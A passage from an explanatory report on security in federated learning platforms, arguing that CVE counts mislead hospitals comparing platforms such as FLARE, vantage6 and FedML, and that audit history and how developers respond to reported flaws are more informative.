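A platform with more CVEs can have fewer unfixed flaws. Suppose platform A has 20 flaws, and outside researchers find ten, all of which the developers publish as CVEs. Platform B has 60 flaws, but few people examine it. They find three, and only one gets a CVE. If both platforms fix every flaw found, A has ten left and B has 57, but a hospital that compares CVE counts will prefer B.

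Real platforms probably differ in the same way. The 19 CVEs for vantage6 include one with a severity score of only 2.7. Developers who publish a flaw that minor probably publish the serious ones too. FATE's privacy leaks, by contrast, were in its ordinary bug list, which a hospital's vulnerability scanner would not check.

A count of zero is especially hard to interpret because it could reflect careful developers, a lack of scrutiny, or a confidential audit like MELLODDY's, which may remove many flaws without producing a public record. A high count isn't proof of quality either, since some platforms do have more flaws than others. A hospital would learn more from the date and scope of the last independent audit and from how the developers have handled past reports.

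The platforms' developers differ widely in how they respond to reported flaws. NVIDIA has released fixes for all seven of the FLARE flaws described earlier. The vantage6 developers published advisories for their flaws, usually with a fixed version and sometimes with a workaround. DataSHIELD's developers announced the covariance attack jointly with the researchers who found it, and released a version with a safer default within about seven months.

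OpenMined left the old PySyft series unpatched, and FedML's developers did not answer the person who reported its unsafe message loading. FedML has two CVEs and FLARE has seven, so a hospital that chose between them by CVE count would pick FedML, which has a known flaw the hospital can't patch.
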